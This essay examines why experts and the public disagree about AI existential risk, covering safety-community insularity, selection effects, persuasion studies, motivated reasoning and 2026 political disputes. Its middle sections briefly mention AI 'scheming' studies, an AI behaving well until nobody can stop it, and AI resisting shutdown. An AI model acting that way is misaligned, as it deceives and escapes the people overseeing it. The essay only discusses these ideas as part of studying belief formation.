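Effective altruists also disagree with one another. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew partly on 61 interviews about effective altruism, existential risk, transhumanism and AI safety. They found two conflicting ideals of philanthropy in the movement, one in which many independent donors bet on radical technological breakthroughs and another in which experts direct money towards steady, measurable progress. Members' backgrounds were much more alike than their opinions. Most were white men aged 25 to 34 on the political left or centre left, and over 90% had a degree.

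The link to eugenics is a matter for historians, and it predates the political attacks on effective altruism in autumn 2026. It is weak evidence about whether an AI would resist being switched off. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which Gebru and Torres's colleagues in computer science use every day.

### Insularity, as insiders describe it

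The strongest evidence of social pressure comes from people inside the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes a small community where researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area and London are often also friends, housemates or partners. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

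Researchers gave Transformer practical reasons for working this way. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were busy.

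Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site whose moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. This requirement keeps discussions at a high level, but it could also keep out critics whose work seems confused to members because it starts from different assumptions.

Several readers of Transformer thought the picture was out of date. One said that organisations now recruit well beyond effective altruism, for example on LinkedIn, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a major conference. These readers have a stake in the field, but their comments show that the community a recruit joins today may differ from the one Ahmed's team studied in 2022.

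Richard Ngo, who worked on policy and safety questions at OpenAI from 2021, describes a different kind of conformity in *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research. He thinks an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" kept researchers from challenging AI companies that claimed to be acting for safety's sake. When a colleague posted a discussion of the community's reluctance to criticise, Ngo himself strongly downvoted it, and he now believes he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. Rereading it, he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was".

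Ngo also describes how trust in a person's judgement spread to other matters. Paul Christiano had argued that AI would improve gradually through further development of existing methods, and he was largely right. Because he worked at OpenAI and didn't criticise it in public, others took his success as support for the company's strategy. Being right about how AI would develop is some evidence of good judgement in general, but much weaker evidence that a particular company should be racing to build it.

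If Ngo is right, conformity in the safety community made people more willing to help companies build powerful systems, as well as more afraid. The LessWrong post *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list of mistakes in which researchers gave up clear thinking about AGI to conform to the outlook of mainstream machine learning. A critic who attributes high estimates of risk to group pressure would have to explain why that pressure sometimes had the opposite effect. Ngo's history is his own interpretation, coloured by regret, and other participants dispute parts of it.

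Close ties also make a consensus weaker evidence. Suppose that 20 colleagues each estimate the chance of an AI takeover, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they rely on the same essays and ask each other for advice. Averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent estimates would. Adding another hundred colleagues would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent estimates cannot exceed two. The same arithmetic applies to engineers who learned to dismiss the subject from the same professors, and to superforecasters who all start from the same historical record. This matters more because, in the adversarial collaboration, forecasters expected to change their views mainly when people like themselves did.

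### How a field can fill with believers

Most people in a field can come to share a view even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers rate the risk of catastrophe high. If 30% of those 100 go into safety work, but only 1% of the other 900 do, then 30 of the 39 safety researchers will rate the risk high.

| | Rate the risk high | Rate the risk low | Share who rate it high |
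|---|---|---|---|
| Enter safety work | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Work elsewhere | 70 | 891 | 7% |
| All researchers | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Who joins and who leaves can make most of the safety field worried about AI risk without anyone changing their mind. If one in ten researchers rates the risk high, and those researchers are 30 times as likely as others to enter the field, worried members will outnumber unworried ones 30 to 9. That is 77% of the field. If six of every nine unworried members later left because they felt out of place, the share would rise to 91%. A visitor who concluded from these figures that studying the risk convinces people, or that the community indoctrinates them, would be wrong in this example.

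The 77% therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the evidence we already had, which is that a tenth of researchers are worried. The 30 who entered may be anxious people, or they may have examined the arguments most carefully. Most people who study asteroid impacts presumably also thought their subject was worth studying before they began.

The same sorting could make the rarity of worry in engineering teams look like a professional judgment that the risk is low. But the sorting is incomplete. Some concerned researchers joined AI companies to influence how they build the technology, and the AI Impacts survey found concern in both industry and academia.

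### What conversations and talks can change

If people change their minds when they hear the arguments, selection can't fully explain their beliefs. Vael Gates, whose interviews supplied the statements in Field's survey, tested this more directly than anyone else had at the time. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked whether they found two arguments valid. The first was that very intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

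Five to six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the people interviewed, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. The best predictor of who would be affected was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49). Their sympathy for the arguments and when they expected AGI didn't predict the effect.

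A single conversation can evidently have a lasting effect on researchers. But Gates asked only whether there had been one, so researchers who became more sceptical could also have said yes. Gates also had no comparison group, and people who enjoyed a conversation may be reluctant to say it made no difference. Researchers who already knew about AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, but the pattern was weak and either selection or persuasion could produce it.

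*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides the before-and-after measurement that Gates lacked. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

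The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their views at all, so the last row is weak evidence that experts become less worried. The difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well is better supported. An argument plausibly changes people's views most when they first hear it, because someone who has known it for years has already decided how convincing it is. Gates saw hints of the same pattern. It would also help explain why Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics changed their views so little, since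 all of them had already spent months on the subject in the 2022 tournament.

For this audience, selection probably mattered more than persuasion. Before Soares spoke, their mean estimate was 34 points above that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, and the event raised it by about six more. Some of the 34-point gap probably comes from the later date and the modified question, which included the assumption that companies would face little outside interference. But the audience was clearly unusual even for Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording.

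Before the event, attendees who knew little about the arguments were about as worried as those who knew a lot. Self-selection could hide a link between knowledge and concern that exists in the wider population. People who have barely heard of AI risk have little reason to spend an evening on it unless the idea already alarms them, whereas those who know the subject may come out of professional interest.

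The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict something like this. Someone who has listened to a persuasive account for an hour knows the conclusion and the main arguments for it, but not yet which parts the people who work on it doubt. But the audience answered minutes after the talk and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. Nobody surveyed them again months later, and Soares is one of the study's two authors.

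### Machine learning and the AI companies

Mainstream machine learning has its own ways of choosing members and deciding what counts as knowledge. Students learn by training a model, measuring it on a shared test and trying to beat the previous score. Their work is more like that of the biologists Knorr Cetina studied than that of the physicists, since researchers often keep a change because it improves the result and explain it later, if at all. Someone who argues that a system nobody has built would fail has nothing to measure, and so is less likely to get a hearing than someone who publishes a failure in a working system.

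According to Ngo, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guided its early alignment research by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. A mathematician would recognise this as a standard way to locate a difficulty, but an engineer might see it as a way to avoid real systems. Gates found that AI researchers who considered moving into alignment wanted to hear about concrete projects close to their existing skills, and concluded that general philosophical ideas were not enough to recruit them.

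Past experience supports the preference for demonstrated failures. In the 1970s some researchers became convinced that apes they had trained could use language, but critics later showed that the researchers had read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Researchers quoted by Transformer warn that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat this mistake. They note that most of these studies come from overlapping authors in one close-knit community, whose members have argued that AGI could arrive soon. They also say that concerned researchers may be prone to read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour. Requiring control conditions and results that outsiders can reproduce would guard against this, whoever does the research.

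A preference for demonstrations is much less reliable for failures that appear only once a system is strong. If an AI could behave well until nobody can stop it, as Bostrom supposed, a field that waits for a demonstration would get one too late. While a sceptical researcher waits for evidence, he in practice treats the risk as low, though he may feel that he has no belief about it. He learned to do so from his teachers, just as a safety researcher learned from hers to take long arguments seriously.

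Reputation also affects what academics are willing to consider. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics used to view the safety community with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger said that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. Some of this distrust came from bad arguments on LessWrong. But academics who dismiss an argument because of the website it appeared on are relying on trust and reputation as much as members of the Alignment Forum do.

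Even in 2022, sympathy for the arguments about AI risk extended beyond the margins of the profession. Among the researchers Gates interviewed, those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments (a correlation of 0.37 in strength, based on 67 people). Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so this one may be partly due to chance.

Interest in AI safety has since grown. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. If more young researchers express concern in the next survey, some will have been persuaded by new evidence and others influenced by the subject's prestige among their classmates. It won't be possible to tell from the increase alone how many belong to each group.

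At AI companies, managers also influence which findings other researchers see. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. Researchers who expected trouble sometimes didn't start a project. A former researcher at the company said the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for talking about its downsides.

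Selection also affects which papers outsiders see. Suppose a company's researchers write 50 reassuring papers and 50 worrying ones, and reviewers let through 90% of the reassuring papers and 45% of the worrying ones. Outsiders would see 45 reassuring papers and about 22 worrying ones, and would think two thirds of the evidence was reassuring when the true figure was half. Anonymous accounts from one company can't establish the real rates. A reader of Transformer also noted that OpenAI had followed Anthropic in starting a blog for alignment research, which makes publishing easier.

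The companies also make it hard to separate one community from another. In Ngo's account, several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its launch brought billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI. The same people could describe WebGPT as safety research to one group of friends and as product development to another.

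Ngo nevertheless explains the two groups very differently. He calls alignment researchers unusually serious and earnest about their effect on the world, but recommends seeing almost all capabilities researchers, who work to make AI more powerful, as driven mainly by local incentives and power. He may have known enough people in both groups to judge. But Bloor warned against this kind of explanation, which credits one's own side with reasons and attributes everyone else's views to social or psychological causes. LeCun does the same from the other side when he attributes effective altruists' fears to paranoia.

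## Motives: money, status and identity on both sides

When people attribute their opponents' beliefs to something other than evidence, they most often point to what those opponents stand to gain. Some critics say that concerned researchers want attention, grants or regulation that helps them, while others say that sceptics want to protect their salaries and shares. These critics usually mean that their opponents sincerely believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and few accuse anyone of lying.

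### How a wish affects a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed a large body of experiments and proposed that people who want to reach a certain conclusion first try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. To do this, they search their memory for facts and rules that support it. People who want to believe they will do well at university, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures. People who reason this way feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite view.

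The need for a justification also limits the bias. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In the experiments, people who disliked a study's conclusion found fewer strengths in its methods, but they could still tell strong methods from weak ones. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company could hardly convince himself that language models can't write code. He is much freer to believe what he wants about how a superintelligent model would behave, because nobody has observed one and he can find respectable arguments on both sides.

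A wish to be right can also improve reasoning. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. So a forecaster who enters a tournament may be more careful than usual, while someone defending a ten-year-old opinion may just look for better arguments for it. Thinking hard doesn't fully remove bias either. In a study of a proposal to raise the drinking age, the people who cared most about the issue thought more about the arguments on both sides, but also found more fault with the ones they disagreed with.

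For years psychologists doubted that motives biased people's reasoning, because prior beliefs could explain the same behaviour. Someone who already believes that a drug is safe has a reason to distrust a study that finds it dangerous, whether or not she owns shares in the manufacturer. Some of the best evidence for motives came from studies of people who had freely agreed to argue for a position they did not hold. They tended to move towards that position afterwards, apparently because they didn't want to feel foolish, but not if they had taken a tranquilliser. A tranquilliser shouldn't make a difference if people are only drawing conclusions from what they already believe.

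Nobody has tried anything similar with AI researchers, whose wishes and existing beliefs are hard to separate. A concerned researcher and a sceptic who read the same evaluation differently may simply be applying the worldviews they already had.

### Toxicologists and their employers

The clearest evidence about experts comes from toxicology. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology for an article that appeared in 1992. A short version, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, reports an "affiliation bias": toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* repeated the survey in 1993 with 150 Canadian toxicologists and compared the two sets of results:

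| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada: the same statement | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Canada: an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |

Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests in general about as much as other toxicologists did, and those in the US trusted them somewhat more. They were more doubtful than other toxicologists only when a test had found cancer. A wish to think well of their employers' products could explain this difference, but a general distrust of animal tests can't.

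There are other possible explanations. Cancer tests often use very high doses, and people who test products for a living may have good reasons to distrust those tests in particular. The Canadian toxicologists in industry had more experience with human subjects and product testing, while the academics did more research and worked more with animals. People who are comfortable with chemicals may also be more likely to take jobs in industry. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities could, on its own, be due to chance. But the American result was in the same direction, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found more favourable attitudes to chemicals in industry than in universities.

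But an employer doesn't determine an expert's opinion. More than a fifth of the American industry toxicologists accepted the unwelcome inference from animals to humans, and about half of the academics did not.

The Canadian survey also tested whether a general sense of danger affects technical judgement. The toxicologists rated 38 hazards, from nuclear power to suntanning, and read technical summaries of evidence about two unnamed chemicals. Those who gave higher ratings overall were somewhat more likely to judge the chemicals dangerous, with correlations of about 0.2. These respondents also tended to hold more egalitarian views and to be more suspicious of people in authority. Such attitudes could influence judgements because the evidence was open to interpretation. Only eight respondents agreed with an official US panel about all four animal studies of one of the chemicals.

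Nuclear power divided scientists in a similar way. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Physicists and engineers may have been defending a technology their professions had created, or they may have understood reactors better. Biologists, though, know more about what radiation does to living cells. Differences between fields are therefore poor evidence of a motive, because people in different fields also know different things.

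Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups were growing more concerned about new technologies partly as a substitute for criticizing American society. Critics of effective altruism now explain fear of AI similarly. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* takes the more even-handed view that ideologies and values influence both the public and scientists, and influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, AI takeover leaves a lot of room for bias, since nobody has experience of a machine that could attempt it.

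The toxicology survey would be easy to adapt for AI researchers. Someone could ask researchers at companies and universities how much they trust a type of safety test, then show half of each group a reassuring result from that test and the other half an alarming one. If company researchers lost confidence in the test only when its result was alarming, the pattern would match the toxicologists'. Existing surveys of AI researchers found only modest differences between workplaces, but they measured general opinions, and the toxicologists' general opinions about animal tests barely differed either.

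### One dataset, 71 teams

Motives could affect how experts analyse data as well as what they say in surveys. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied an experiment in which 158 social scientists in 71 teams used the same data to examine whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

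Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. The difference in the average estimate was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills and size. The adjusted gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the results. Five decisions about how to design the statistical model accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the teams. Each team could get the answer it preferred by choosing among defensible models, without falsifying anything, much as Kunda's account would predict.

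But the finding may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data and found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. A blog post about their work, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants.

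The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers' politics affect their results. It is also weak evidence against an effect, because only a few teams opposed immigration and a modest bias would have been hard to detect.

A reader of the blog post raised the more basic objection that it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration would want. Many left-wing academics would like immigration to strengthen support for welfare, whereas some libertarians favour it partly because they hope it will weaken that support. Explanations of beliefs about AI based on motives have the same weakness, since an executive raising money might want investors to think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, or so reliable that they have nothing to fear.

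### Keeping a place in the group

People can also be motivated to protect their standing among people like themselves. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he could lose friends if he disagrees with them about it. It may be in his interest to interpret the evidence as they do, even if they are mistaken. The same could be true of a safety researcher whose housemates all fear AI, or an engineer whose colleagues find the subject embarrassing.

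Kahan's best-known experiment suggested that ability makes this worse. Participants interpreted a small table of numbers, supposedly from a skin cream test or a study of a gun control law. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but on the gun control version they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were the most divided. Kahan suggested that they used their skill to find the mistake in a result they disliked but not in one they liked.

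If this applied to AI, clever researchers would be especially good at defending whatever their group believes, but later studies have had trouble repeating the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a large, representative American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. People may still judge evidence by whether it suits their side, but it is now doubtful that skilled people do so more, which is the part of Kahan's theory that matters most for experts. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats some key questions about motivated reasoning in general as open.

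Psychologists also disagree about whether some political groups are more prone to it than others. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists who had published conflicting answers. They considered 44 ways to measure rigid thinking but could agree on only one, how far people change their beliefs when they see new evidence. Among 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the conservative would be more rigid about 51% of the time.

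These studies don't justify assuming that motivated reasoning is mainly the other side's problem. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. He says this finding should humble us, unless motivated reasoning leads us to notice the bias only in people who disagree with us.

### Do forecasters expect AI in time to save them?

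Only one hypothesis about motives seems to have been tested directly on AI forecasts. The hypothesis is that people who fear death want to believe that advanced AI will arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law after two people whose remarks had suggested it to him. One of them, Pattie Maes of MIT, had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that each forecaster expected this at about the time he would turn seventy.

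Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this with a database of predictions made since 1950. For 95 of them, Armstrong worked out a single date for human-level AI, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one. For 55 predictions, they could also estimate when the forecaster would probably die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than the 17% or so that would do so by chance if predictions were spread evenly over the 30 years on each side of that date.

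AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test. If everyone expected to live to 80 and to see AI arrive just then, a 30-year-old would predict a 50-year wait and a 60-year-old a 20-year wait. In a version of the same data, however, the correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, so age made practically no difference.

These results count against a specific form of wishful thinking. They don't rule out a vaguer hope of seeing AI in one's lifetime, which Kelly's small search found many people expected to do. Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from death, but a computer copy of one's mind might. The wish could therefore be stronger among the forecasters Maes studied, but nobody kept her data. The database contains only predictions that people chose to make public, and optimists may be more likely to enter the field and to publish forecasts that AI will arrive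 soon.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked for a career motive. A researcher who expects AI in about 20 years can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retiring. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 were for a date 16 to 25 years away, and the predictions they attributed to non-experts followed almost the same pattern. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet and so had not separated experts from non-experts. They agreed with her correction. The error doesn't affect their test of life expectancy, which didn't use that column.

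Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasters by field. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. A career motive would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people who expect human-level AI fairly soon tend to go and work on it.

All these tests concern when AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Someone who hoped that AI would save his life would want it to arrive early and be safe, but neither concerned researchers nor sceptics typically believe both.

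### What each motive predicts

Accusations about motives are much more common than tests of them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, listed possible motives for talk of extinction in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He suggested that companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including developers who give their models away. Entrepreneurs can suggest to investors that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Ng also argued that alarming statements attract attention and let companies and politicians pose as saviours, and that new rules create business for firms that help others comply.

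Ng also said he had seen people make mild warnings, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist over time. He thought that after a few steps, some of them kept going because they wanted to be consistent with what they had already said.

Critics of sceptics list similar motives. A sceptical researcher's salary may depend on building AI quickly, and shares in his company may be worth more if governments don't regulate it. He may be proud of his life's work and dislike hearing that it could kill people. If he distrusts regulation in general, he may resist any claim that seems to call for it.

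Each of these motives predicts behaviour that an observer could look for:

| Alleged motive | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned:** attention | Warnings get stronger as the audience grows | The same estimate in anonymous surveys |
| **Concerned:** funding | Estimates rise when a funder takes an interest | The view survives the loss of a grant |
| **Concerned:** regulatory advantage | Support only for rules that mainly burden rivals | Support for rules that would slow one's own company most |
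| **Concerned:** consistency | No change after one's stated reasons fail | Public revisions in both directions |
| **Sceptical:** salary | Worry appears soon after leaving an AI company | Scepticism came before the job and outlasts it |
| **Sceptical:** equity | People with larger stakes are more sceptical | The view stays the same after selling the shares |
| **Sceptical:** pride in the work | Doubts only about the dangers of one's own methods | Public warnings about one's own methods |
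| **Sceptical:** dislike of regulation | The risk seems smaller once someone proposes a law | Accepting the risk while opposing the law |

None of this behaviour is conclusive. A researcher who becomes worried after leaving a company may have needed distance to think, or may now feel free to admit what he believed all along. But the order of events rules out some explanations. LeCun dismissed fears of AI takeover for years before he founded AMI Labs, so his stake in that company can't have produced his opinion, though his long career at Meta or his pride in the field he helped to create could have.

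The existing surveys also limit how much these motives can explain. The thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions got no publicity for their answers, yet their median estimate was still 5%. Ng's incentives may explain why some people talk so loudly about AI risk, but not why an unknown researcher would answer 10% in a survey. If salaries and shares were the main source of scepticism, researchers at companies should be far less worried than academics, but in the surveys they weren't. But concerned people who join companies to influence them could hide some of the effect of money.

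Ng wrote that any particular person's motives for believing in the danger are "hard to guess", and that he usually prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also thinks people should state their own motives openly, and said he strongly favours open source. He runs a fund that starts AI companies, so a critic could easily list motives for him too. His caution about individuals is better supported than his list of incentives, because his only evidence that those incentives change what people believe is his own observations.

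### September 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave both sides many chances to accuse each other. On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts had 173 million views by September 25, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of over 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

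Attention is the easiest motive to suggest for Coxon, since he got an enormous amount of it. Money is harder to suggest. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who criticised him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), repeats press reports that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, or became his. Anthropic was about to go public, so he probably gave up a considerable sum. Few people would do that for a belief they didn't hold, though a sincere belief can still be false.

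Goertzel mostly objects that Coxon belonged to effective altruism before he joined OpenAI, whereas news reports described a programmer who looked at what he was building and became alarmed. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly won a scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. He went to work at OpenAI only after that. Goertzel concludes that Coxon had already formed his opinion when he joined the companies and that he timed his departure, though he grants that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt".

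If the dates are right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw inside the companies, because he might have been worried regardless of what he saw. But the scholarship isn't evidence that anyone paid for his opinion. Foundations give such awards to people who already share their concerns, and Goertzel himself describes the exact figure as online gossip. Goertzel also has as much pride and money at stake as the people he criticises, because he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and runs a company that pursues it.

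Hubinger's case is different because he stayed at Anthropic. According to Axios, he said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some people thought his post was marketing, but marketing should have presented AI as dangerous and Anthropic's product as the safe one, which is the saviour role that Ng described. Admitting to having no plan seems unlikely to reassure investors just before a listing, although it could still impress people who take candour as a sign of trustworthiness.

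Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week he gave his warning. New directors usually have reasons to calm people down, so the warning seems to go against his interest. But OpenAI may also benefit from having someone known for worrying about AI on its board. The motives of the big companies' leaders are just as hard to infer. Johnston reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. A limit on that pace would restrict their own companies first, but it might also stop smaller rivals from catching up. Which companies it favoured would depend on the details of the rule.

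Other people attacked the movement behind the warnings. According to Johnston, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Johnston suspected the AI industry of supporting this campaign. Using AI tools, he collected over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Posts of each type rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

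Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that oppose AI regulation, such as the industry-backed Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that people who accuse the safety movement of running a paid influence campaign are open to the same accusation.

Johnston's data are good evidence that people with an interest in avoiding regulation amplified the attacks. They are much weaker evidence of coordination, because a viral event makes many people post at once without a plan. He found the accounts by searching for the attacks and didn't analyse the safety side's posts in the same way, though he acknowledges that well-funded groups promote its message too. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who consider talk of extinction industry hype. Most importantly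 for this report, few of the accounts he names belong to AI researchers. Scientists with nothing to gain may believe, after years of thought, the same argument that a lobbyist spreads because it helps his clients.

Williams (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of the movement, was an early investor in Anthropic, which gives this some support. Goertzel thinks effective altruists entered the companies to slow AI down, and Williams thinks they are now too attached to the companies to do it. Both could be right about different people, or about the same people at different times.

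### A political divide among the public

Fear of AI is meanwhile becoming part of political identity in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and 2026:

| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Over those three years, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Conservatives had been slightly more concerned at the start, and liberals were much more concerned by the end. Both groups could see that AI had improved enormously, so if people were responding only to that, concern should have risen in both. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns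 are rising quickly* (2026).

Kahan's theory would explain this as people adopting the view that marks them as members of their group. Another possible explanation is that liberals and conservatives follow different news. Liberals may also have become more afraid of AI because they distrust the government that oversees it, and some people may have changed the political label they use for themselves.

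The divide may be new, or may depend on the question asked. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, measured Americans' concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Political alignment had no significant effect on their overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

These polls surveyed the public, and people who know the technology may not follow the same pattern. In March 2026 YouGov found that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But the industry employs salespeople and accountants as well as engineers, and the poll did not separate out the few who do AI research.

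## When the cause of a belief counts against it

Some American liberals probably fear AI partly because other liberals do. That doesn't show that AI is safe, or even that these people lack a good reason for their fear. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonizing skin disease that can cause self-loathing. One theory is that the disease led Marx to think that workers under capitalism become estranged from their work and from themselves. Even if the theory is right, a critic would still have to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave.

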